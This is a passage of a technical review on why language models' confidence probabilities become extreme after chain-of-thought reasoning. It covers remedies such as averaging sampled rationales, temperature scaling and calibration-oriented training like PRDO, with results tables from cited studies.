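| Model | Correct | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
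|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |

Between the first two models, ECE fell by 0.51 while accuracy rose by 0.56, so the second model was apparently no less confident than the first. Skywork, which is the second model with further reinforcement learning, was less accurate than the second model but still had a lower ECE, so its confidence must have come down. AUROC improved at both steps, so even the first change made confidence somewhat better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

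Mei and colleagues also found that calibration error depended on accuracy across question sets. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1, as we would expect from a model that is almost equally confident on easy and hard sets. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four models they tested, the correlation was −0.69.

### Stated confidence and token probability side by side

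Kumaran measured answer-token probability and stated confidence on the same answers. In four models that answered without reasoning, answer-token probability predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose from ten levels, and 0.51 to 0.68 when they wrote a number from 0 to 100.

After reasoning, the advantage mostly disappeared, and stated confidence ranked answers better in four of seven comparisons. In these tests, the models saw their own rationale but had to state their confidence without further reasoning. The table gives the AUROCs, including those for Qwen3-235B with reasoning turned off.

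| Model | Questions | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | SimpleQA | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B, after reasoning | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B, after reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B, after reasoning | SuperGPQA (hard) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after reasoning | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
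| Gemini 3 Flash, after reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after reasoning | SuperGPQA (hard) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The four rows for Qwen3-235B on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro come closest to a direct test of whether reasoning affects token probability and stated confidence differently. With reasoning on, token probability lost most of its ability to rank answers, while stated confidence ranked them about as well as before on SimpleQA and better on MMLU-Pro. A study using only MMLU-Pro could therefore find that reasoning helps or hurts, depending on which measure it used.

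The comparison is imperfect because the two modes used different prompts and reasoning changed some of the answers. Kumaran also read most of the probabilities shortly before the rationale ended, to limit saturation. Humanity's Last Exam has no answer options, so its token score comes from the whole written answer. Gemini's results also show that token probability can remain the better measure on easier questions.

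Like stated confidence, P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct, but like answer-token probability, it is read from a token's probability. This combination may explain why prompted reasoning did less harm to the yes-or-no question used by Welch and colleagues than to answer-token probability.

Kumaran's main finding is a reason for caution about stated confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC over 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.80 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. Token probability showed no reliable difference between the two.

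Stated confidence would be expected to predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict abstention almost perfectly, but it will predict correctness only as well as the model can judge it. To control for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain in the models without reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. So stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

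The same check is less convincing after reasoning, because token probability is then itself a poor guide to correctness. The finding also doesn't invalidate the improvements reported by Yoon and colleagues and by Podolak and Verma, who scored confidence against the correct answers.

### Different models and different prompts

A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in its training as well as its use of a rationale, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the rationale's effect. Qwen3-32B avoids this problem because a user can switch its reasoning mode on and off. Yoon and colleagues report that its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with the mode on. However, the 0.063 comes from a set of results identical to the set reported for QwQ, so it may belong to QwQ.

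Their experiment with worked examples is more reliable. They put three rationales by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the prompts of three ordinary models, without further training. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.309 to 0.269 even though its accuracy dropped by three points. The examples may also have shown the models which levels of confidence to choose, but that alone would not explain the better ranking. So models can improve in this way without being trained to reason.

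How a study asks for confidence can matter as much as which model it tests. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence together, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, well below DeepSeek-V3's 0.515. When they asked for the confidence in a second round, R1's ECE rose to 0.551, higher than the 0.500 of V3, the ordinary model.

Mei and colleagues varied the second request. They gave a model's rationale to a fresh copy of the model, which then rated the original answer. A neutral request to think about the uncertainty slightly raised the average ECE, while a request to find flaws in the rationale lowered it. This fits the evidence that the improvement comes from written doubts. But only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini benefited, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing its own reasoning.

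## How can a usable probability be recovered without retraining?

Without changing the model's weights, a user can keep the accuracy of reasoning and get a usable probability by sampling more rationales, reading the probability at a different point, or correcting it afterwards. Rescaling is enough if the probabilities are too extreme but in the right order. If the order is also wrong, the user needs new information, either from another rationale or from a probability read at a different point.

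### Sample several rationales and average the readouts

For P(True), the procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model the question and the proposed answer, and ask it to reason before giving a verdict.
2. Sample a rationale at a temperature above zero, stop at the verdict position, and record the normalised probability of "True".
3. Return to the original prompt, without the earlier rationale in the text, and repeat until there are K readouts.
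4. Average the K readouts.

The result estimates p(x), the average probability over all the rationales the model could write. Removing earlier rationales matters because, as Welch and colleagues found, a model that can see its previous attempts tends to repeat them with a probability close to 1.

If the interface hides probabilities, the user can instead take the fraction of the K written verdicts that are "True". When the readouts are saturated, this fraction is almost the same as their average. If every readout is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, the two differ by at most 0.01.

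In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained small Gemma models to check a solution step by step and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales in the same way. A solution that failed to convert 90 minutes into hours scored 0.2498, and one with an algebra mistake scored 0.438. These are very close to 8/32 and 14/32, which suggests that nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1 and that the average was in effect the fraction of rationales that led to "Yes".

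The averaged score picked correct solutions better than a single rationale did, even when it averaged only two. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how many problems the chosen solutions solved, so the result is evidence about ranking, not calibration. They also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that hadn't been trained as a verifier, to write 32 rationales per solution. It still did worse than the trained verifiers, so averaging doesn't remove the need for a good verifier.

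### How many samples are enough?

When readouts are saturated, the standard error of the average is about

√(p(1 − p) / K)

For a claim whose true average is p = 0.7, the standard error with ten samples is 0.145, so the estimate will often come out at 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Ten samples do better than this suggests if the goal is a lower Brier score. Variance between rationales raises the Brier score, and averaging K independent readouts divides both that variance and the increase it causes by K. In the earlier example of rationales that varied by chance, ten samples lower the score from 0.412 to 0.210 + 0.202/10 = 0.230, which is about nine-tenths of the improvement possible from averaging.

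Ten matching verdicts don't justify a probability of 1. If 90% of a model's rationales support "True", ten sampled rationales will all support it about 35% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote each for "True" and "False" turns ten out of ten into 11/12, or 0.92, which is a safer estimate.

This method requires generating K rationales instead of one. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions per problem from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Solutions to competition mathematics problems averaged 3,761 tokens, so each problem took about 60,000. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 78.6% to 92.0% on these problems and from 86.2% to 91.0% on school mathematics.

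*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute. It converts an easily computed score into an estimate of agreement, meaning how often the model would repeat its answer. One extra answer to a question is weak evidence of how consistent the model is on that question, but extra answers to many questions can show how often answers with a given score are repeated. The method needs no correctness labels, but its estimate can only be as good a guide to correctness as agreement itself.

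Giving confident rationales more weight in the vote has not helped. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Mallappa likewise found no consistent gain from dropping low-confidence solutions before the vote.

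*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev and colleagues) estimates the same average over rationales, then deliberately makes it more extreme by raising each answer's average probability to a power and normalising. With a power of 2, a 0.7 to 0.3 split becomes 0.84 to 0.16. This can help a model produce the right answer, but a user who wants a calibrated probability should keep the original 0.7.

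### Errors that most rationales share

Averaging P(True) over several rationales evens out their disagreements, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. If all ten rationales for 17 × 24 work out 17 × 4 as 58, the average P(True) for the wrong answer, 398, will be near 1.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often GPT-4.1 repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to science questions from GPQA Diamond. The model answered each question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Used as a confidence score, agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41.

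That condition did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In a separate comparison, Ding asked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for reasoning, and its error rate at 80% agreement or more fell from 39% to 28% and its ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. Reasoning made agreement a better measure of confidence here, partly because the model also answered more questions correctly.

Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 0.609 to 0.744 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

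For P(True), the fall in that share matters more than whether the wrong answers match. On an open question, a correct answer reached by 40% of rationales can still be the most common if the wrong answers are scattered. P(True) allows only two verdicts, so all the wrong ones are the same, and a correct verdict with 40% support is always outvoted.

It is better to keep the average over rationales as a probability than to round it to a verdict. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested, and that even the answers with the highest agreement were unreliable. If 30% of a model's rationales support the correct verdict, a vote will almost always choose the wrong one with apparent certainty, while the average still gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.3.

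Ding shuffled the options and found that some agreement comes from their position. A user who labels the verdicts with letters can make "True" option A in half of the samples and option B in the other half, without drawing any more samples.

### Read the verdict first, or combine the two readings

Reading P(True) before any reasoning takes the least compute. It avoids the extra saturation but gives up any benefit from the rationale. This worked well for judges that score texts. Wang and colleagues tested four judges and found that leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons when they used the mean score.

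Chegini and colleagues combined both readings by giving them equal weight:

combined score = ½ × (verdict-first probability + rationale-first probability)

Reasoning had already helped QwQ-32B on the COVID-19 answers, and the combined score raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate further, from 70.6% to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues report that the combined score matched or beat the better of the two modes on both accuracy and recall across their six hallucination test sets.

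An invented example shows how the average of two scores can perform better than either score alone. Each score is the probability that a source document does *not* support an answer.

| Answer | Verdict first | After a rationale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.65 |
| Not supported by the source | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

When the model reasons first, the wrong answer scores slightly higher than the correct one, so any threshold that rejects the wrong answer also rejects the correct one. Averaging each answer's rationale-first and verdict-first scores ranks the two correctly, because the verdict-first scores differ much more than the saturated rationale-first scores. A rationale-first score near 1 also keeps the average above 0.5 in almost every case, so at the default threshold the average usually gives the same verdict as the rationale-first score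 and keeps its accuracy.

The method should work less well if the verdict-first scores are also close to 0 or 1, as they were for Qwen3 4B on trivia, because the averages would then cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1. Chegini and colleagues tested the combination on hallucination detection and measured accuracy and recall, so their results don't show whether the average is calibrated.

Ding tried a different combination on 50 GPQA questions, averaging the ranks that several confidence measures gave each answer. The combined score had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement and 0.39 for P(True), but it ranked answers no better than agreement alone. The low ECE may be partly automatic, because ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, and GPT-4.1 mini was right about half the time on GPQA in Ding's main tests.

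A verdict-first reading adds one pass through the prompt, which takes little compute compared with generating a long rationale. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which reads a form of P(True) from the tokens "1" and "0", warns that reasoning models can complicate this reading because they may write control tokens or more reasoning before the digit. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses equal averaging to make training targets when the direct probability is below 0.8.

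### Rescale the probabilities with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides the logit gap by one fitted number, T:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False) / T))

A T above 1 makes the probability less extreme. The table shows the effect of two values.

| Logit gap | T = 1 | T = 2.5 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 11.5 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
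| 24 | almost exactly 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Gaps as large as 24 do occur. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a model judged evidence with a single letter, and the three letters it did not choose had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. With a gap that large between two answers, even a T of 5 leaves the chosen one at 0.99 or higher.

Temperature scaling divides every gap between the True and False logits by the same positive number, so it never changes the order of true-or-false verdicts. AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate therefore stay the same. With more than two options, the order can change. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 0.60 on one question and splits the rest equally among three other answers. On another question, it gives its chosen answer 0.58 and nearly all the rest to one other answer. At T = 2.5, the 0.60 becomes about 0.38 and the 0.58 becomes about 0.53,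 which reverses their order.

T must come from labelled examples, because the logits don't show how often the verdicts are right. If a model's probabilities after a rationale are all 0.999 and 80% of its verdicts are correct, the right T is about 5. Suppose its verdict-first probabilities are all 0.99 and 86% of those verdicts are correct, so the right T is about 2.5. Using that T on the rationale-first probabilities would give 0.94, 14 points too high.

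The examples used to fit T should therefore match the intended use in the kind of question, prompt and rationale, and in the point where the user reads the probability. Kumaran fitted a separate T for each model and question set on 500 or 1,000 questions that were not in the main test, and chose the value with the lowest ECE.

Two related methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the logit gap by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also correct a general bias toward "True". Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises, so it can follow a more complicated curve but may give different scores the same probability.

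*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on mathematics answers from five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It applied temperature scaling to answer-token probabilities, Platt scaling to P(True), and isotonic regression to both. Calibration generally improved on the kind of problem the corrections were fitted on, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labelled examples. However, a correction that worked when moved from one dataset or model to another could fail in the opposite direction.

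Fifty examples give only a rough correction. If 40 of 50 saturated verdicts are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

In the same study, appending P(True)'s true-or-false question to a finished solution gave similar calibration to asking it in a new prompt, and required the model to process 88% fewer extra tokens.

Rescaling can't fix a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Althoubi's study, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower ones when it was on. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the answer-token probabilities of three Qwen3.5 models acting as judges. No positive T can raise those above 0.5. Clamping, which Bai and colleagues used on their training labels,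 can't correct the order either, and it creates ties.

### Read the probability before the reasoning ends

If the probability becomes extreme as the rationale reaches its conclusion, a user can try measuring it earlier. Kumaran let the model finish, kept the first 95% of the rationale's tokens, and sent them back in a separate request for the model's current answer. Applying temperature scaling to the log-probabilities of the answer options then gave the confidence. The extra request leaves the original answer unchanged and generates only one token, though the model must process most of its rationale again.

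This left more variation in the probabilities on two question sets, but that doesn't necessarily make them more informative. On the hard tier of SuperGPQA, where the early reading ranked Gemini 3 Flash's answers little better than chance, Kumaran used the finished rationale instead.

A fixed percentage is unlikely to suit every model. In the experiments of Scalena and colleagues, the answer's probability often jumped long before the 95% point, and earlier in some models than in others. It would be better to use labelled examples to find the checkpoint whose scores best rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

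Letting the model finish the rationale many times from each checkpoint, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues do, would take about as much compute as sampling several rationales.

A user can also estimate confidence from the rationale's text or its token probabilities. Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than using only the final answer's tokens, for every model and question set. But such scores can have little to do with correctness. In Mallappa's study, a popular score based on the least confident stretch of a solution mostly measured the solution's length. Once length was controlled for, the score ranked solutions to the same problem no better than chance.

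Qi and colleagues use the content of the rationale, including whether its separate checks support the final verdict. Their method needs no log-probabilities or extra calls, but it does need labelled examples to combine its signals. It had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini, and raised those of the Qwen3.5 models to between 0.56 and 0.70.

### Argue for both verdicts before judging

A rationale usually ends up supporting one verdict. A prompt could instead ask for the best case that the proposed answer is right, then the best case that it is wrong, and then the verdict. None of the studies cited for the other remedies tests this with P(True), so its value is uncertain.

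Results on related questions suggest that the arguments for "True" and "False" should be in the same text and that neither should state a verdict. If the model argued for "True" in one run and "False" in another, copying the conclusion would give readouts near 1 and 0 for every claim, and the average would be about 0.5 whether or not the claim was true. Verdicts should be left out because the earlier experiments with altered rationales suggest that a stated conclusion has much more influence than an implied one.

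The argument that comes last may have more influence, so a careful user would run both orders and average the logit gaps. This would roughly double the computation required.

The best evidence for making a model argue against its answer comes from stated confidence. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives from a model's rationales, its stated confidence became much less well calibrated. But asking models to find flaws helped only two of those Mei and colleagues tested. A model made to argue against 17 × 24 = 408 might also invent an objection, which could lower its confidence in a correct answer.

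The table compares the remedies by what they can repair and what they require.

| Remedy | Can repair | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average several readouts | Calibration and ranking, except for errors most rationales share | Verdict-token probabilities | One rationale per sample |
| Count agreement | The same, but with few distinct scores | Written verdicts | One rationale per sample |
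| Read the verdict first | Often ranking at strict thresholds; calibration varies by model | Verdict-token probabilities without reasoning | No rationale, but possibly lower accuracy |
| Average the verdict-first and rationale-first scores | Ranking; effect on calibration untested | Verdict-token probabilities in both modes | One rationale and one extra pass through the prompt |
| Temperature scaling | Calibration | Log-probabilities and labelled examples | Labelling, then almost nothing per claim |
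| Read at a checkpoint | Some saturation; no clear gain in ranking | The rationale's text and log-probabilities partway through | A second pass through most of the rationale |
| Argue for both verdicts | Unknown | Verdict-token probabilities | Two arguments, or four to cover both orders |

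## What part does training play, and can it correct the effect?

Most current models finish training with reinforcement learning, and a reward for correct answers favours probabilities near 0 or 1. Training with a different objective can make the probabilities a model gives after reasoning much less extreme. The evidence for this comes from small models and is stronger for multiple-choice answers than for true-or-false verdicts.

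### Why rewarding correct answers favours certainty

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The model faces a group of claims that it can't tell apart, 70% of which are true. If it gives "True" a probability of u and picks its verdict accordingly, its expected reward is

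0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

The reward is 0.58 at u = 0.7 and 0.70 at u = 1, so the best policy is to answer "True" every time. That makes sense if the only goal is to get as many correct verdicts as possible, but the probability then doesn't reflect that three in ten verdicts are wrong.

The Brier score is best at u = 0.7, as the first section showed. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct verdict, is also best there. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on labelled examples, normally uses the log score under the name cross-entropy.

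Each claim in the group is either true or false, so a model that could tell them all apart would do best under any of these objectives by giving the correct verdict a probability of 1. Gao and colleagues point out that the objectives differ only because real models have limited capacity and training. When a model can't tell the claims apart, a reward for correctness pushes it towards certainty, while a proper score pushes its probability towards the share of those claims that are true.

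*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz and colleagues, predicts that this reward would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident, but does not test the prediction. An exploratory experiment by Gao and colleagues comes close to testing it. They first trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B with the Brier score, then trained them for another 400 steps with either the same objective or a reward for correct answers. The models always reasoned briefly before answering. The table shows how many of their wrong answers had a readout of at least 0.99.

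| Task | More training with the Brier score | Training with a reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| Judging whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct | 6.0% | 71.0% |

The reward made readouts more extreme on both tasks. On MMLU-Pro, it also made them worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but on the mathematics task it improved both ranking and accuracy.

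### Labels compared with rewards

Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about training methods in general. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Reinforcement learning repeatedly increases the probability of whatever scored above average, even if only slightly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Its loss depends on how much more probable the better reply has become relative to the worse one, so it does not tie either probability to a frequency.

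Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's moderation data, and also tested it on a related dataset it had not trained on. Confidence is the probability of the answer or safety label. Each cell below gives accuracy and ECE, averaged here over the three models.

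| Test questions | Before this training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibration. Reinforcement learning also lowered the ECE, but mostly because the models got more answers right. On CommonsenseQA, the average confidence implied by accuracy plus ECE was about 0.98 both before and after reinforcement learning, and 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning.

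This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised models answered immediately and the reinforcement-learning models reasoned first, so some of the difference in ECE could come from the rationale. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint of each model by its performance on the test set, which probably makes all the trained models look better than they are.

Xie and colleagues kept the rationale out of it. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and read P(True) immediately after the yes-or-no question about a finished answer. Here are the results for trivia and GSM8K:

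| Training | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.908 | 0.050 | 0.897 | 0.030 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.191 | 0.799 | 0.052 |
| DPO | 0.851 | 0.172 | 0.629 | 0.047 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best P(True) results, but the model had been trained on the same yes-or-no question, with labelled examples of its own right and wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on other data might not improve P(True) at all.

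Xie and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But in this table, the only result worse than the released model's is DPO's AUROC on GSM8K. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its probabilities were extreme from the start and another round could do less damage.

Supervised fine-tuning can also lower accuracy if the examples don't suit the model. Training on GSM8K's written solutions reduced the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. Xie and colleagues used this latter version.

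### Is it the training or the rationale?

Yaldiz and colleagues use "base" for the Qwen3 models as released, though the word often means a model trained only to predict text. Xie and colleagues note that the last stage of those models' training was reinforcement learning. The saturation that Yaldiz and colleagues found therefore doesn't show whether a purely pretrained model would saturate too.

Separating the two causes requires four measurements:

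| | Verdict first | After a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | Roughly calibrated with solved examples in the prompt (Kadavath and colleagues) | Not measured in the studies discussed here |
| Trained further | Often extreme already | Usually more extreme |

The left column shows that training has an effect even when the model writes no rationale. This fits the 2022 finding that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of models trained on human preferences. The bottom row shows an effect of adding a rationale while training stays the same, as when Welch and colleagues prompted the same models with and without reasoning.

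The empty cell matters because the theories predict different results for it. Xie and colleagues argue that pretraining promotes calibration, which might suggest that a pretrained model's probabilities would be moderate even after a rationale. The copying explanation predicts extreme probabilities in pretrained models too, because it holds that text prediction itself causes them. *Constitutional AI* doesn't settle this, because Bai and colleagues used different models with and without reasoning.

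### An extra loss on the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues concluded from their reasoning swap that training has to act directly on the answer token. Their method rewards the rationale as usual, but trains the answer token with cross-entropy towards a target. The target puts all the probability on the model's answer if that answer is correct, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it is wrong.

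They chose an even spread because lowering a wrong answer's probability any further could make another option the most probable, and the model would then write a rationale for one answer but give another.

For two verdicts, this target turns out to be well chosen. Take the claims above, 70% of which are true, and suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7. It then answers "True" correctly 49% of the time (target 1), answers "False" correctly 9% of the time (target 0), and is wrong the other 42% of the time (target 0.5). The average target is

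0.49 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70

This equals the probability the model already gives, so on average the loss doesn't change it. But with five options, if one is right 70% of the time and the other four share the rest equally, the probability settles at about 0.44, which is too low.

The loss reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. It lowered ECE relative to ordinary reinforcement learning in all 12 combinations of model and test set, and accuracy stayed about the same. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the average ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.131, still well above the 0.074 for supervised fine-tuning.

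For the smallest model, making the loss five times as strong reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096. The model may have become underconfident on the easier OpenBookQA questions, which would fit the calculation for more than two options, but the paper doesn't give the direction of the error.

A developer who only wants better calibration may not need this method. On the moderation data, isotonic regression after ordinary reinforcement learning gave an ECE between 0.041 and 0.049, while the extra loss on its own gave 0.071 to 0.087. Using both was better still. The extra loss has a clearer advantage in ranking, which rescaling a two-way verdict can't substantially improve. It raised AUROC in all six comparisons on safety labels. The largest gain was for the smallest model on the moderation data, from 0.567 to 0.779.

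### Scoring the readout after each rationale

Gao and colleagues replace the reward with a proper score. Their method, Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO), has the model write four rationales for each training question and reads its probabilities for the options after each one. Training improves the Brier score of each set of probabilities separately and does not reward the rationales. A penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities keeps the reasoning much as it was, so the training mainly changes how the model turns a rationale into a probability.

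PRDO was tested on four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, using answer-token probabilities on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The comparison models were trained for the same number of steps but rewarded for correct answers. They gave 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% for the models trained with PRDO.

Accuracy on this test was also 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher with PRDO, so the less extreme probabilities did not come with fewer correct answers. The ranking improved too, even though the researchers had fitted a temperature for every model.

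The next table shows which parts of the method mattered for Qwen3-0.6B. AURC is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers to keep. Lower is better. The table gives ECE before temperature scaling and AURC after it.

| Training objective | Reasons first? | Correct | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | yes | 28.0% | 0.448 | 0.660 |
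| Reward for correct sampled answers | yes | 31.9% | 0.614 | 0.605 |
| Expected reward, computed from the probabilities | yes | 34.3% | 0.564 | 0.548 |
| Brier score of the average of four readouts | yes | 33.8% | 0.289 | 0.516 |
| Log score | no | 34.2% | 0.176 | 0.473 |
| Log score of each readout | yes | 35.0% | 0.185 | 0.454 |
| Brier score of each readout (PRDO) | yes | 35.5% | 0.120 | 0.444 |

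PRDO adjusts the probabilities directly, while ordinary reinforcement learning has to learn from sampled answers. The third row shows a control for whether this difference alone explains why PRDO works. The control also adjusts the probabilities directly, but towards the highest expected reward. Its ECE stayed high, which supports the argument that the reward itself favours certainty.

Comparing the two rows with a log score helps separate the effect of training from that of the rationale, because only one of the two models reasoned. Their ECE was almost the same, and for Qwen3-1.7B it was lower with the rationale (0.135) than without it (0.177). A rationale therefore need not make a model more overconfident if the training includes readouts taken after rationales.

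Scoring only the average of the four readouts worked less well than scoring each readout separately. By the Brier identity from earlier, disagreement between readouts improves the score of their average, so a model can score well on the average with one readout that is too high and another that is too low, but someone who samples a single rationale gets only one of them. Scoring each readout separately even improved the average readout in all four combinations of the two Qwen3 models and two tasks.

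Training on rationales from the original model gave about the same Brier score and AURC as training on those the model generated as it trained. This suggests that PRDO improves the readout more than the reasoning.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the better ranking would help in practice by looking for a threshold on separate questions, with a statistical margin meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. They found such a threshold in 10 of 12 PRDO training runs, but in none for the reward-trained models. With these thresholds, Phi-4-mini, the largest model, could answer 34% to 38% of the test questions, and Qwen3-1.7B could answer 10% to 16%.

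These are weak models by current standards, and they reasoned for at most 256 tokens on MMLU-Pro. About 27% of Qwen3-1.7B's rationales reached that limit after PRDO training, so its probability was often measured after unfinished reasoning. That probably makes moderate probabilities easier to get than after a long, finished rationale.

### The test closest to P(True)

Gao and colleagues also tested PRDO on a true-or-false task. The model saw a GSM8K problem with a proposed final answer, reasoned briefly about whether the answer was correct, and finished with "yes" or "no". The researchers normalised the probabilities of the two words to get P(True) after this reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the proposed answers, and about 53% of the 1,260 in the test were correct.

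When Qwen3-0.6B judged its own answers, PRDO improved the ranking but reduced accuracy. AURC fell from about 0.19 with reward training to 0.10, while the share of correct verdicts fell from 81.9% to 79.2%. The Brier score hardly changed.

The choice between the two depends on how the verdicts are used. With an error limit of 20%, all of the reward-trained model's verdicts could be accepted in two training runs, but the third run had no usable threshold. With a limit of 10%, none of the runs had one. PRDO met the 10% limit in all three runs by accepting 25% to 34% of the verdicts, of which 3.8% to 7.2% were wrong. PRDO would suit a system that can send the rest to a person, while the reward-trained model would suit one that has to use every verdict.

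PRDO's loss of accuracy varied between training runs. Gao and colleagues added two runs, and PRDO was 2.9 points more accurate in one and 4.7 points less accurate in the other. Over all five runs, it was 2.0 points less accurate on average. On a different set of arithmetic problems, the same PRDO models were less accurate in every run, by 4.0 points on average.

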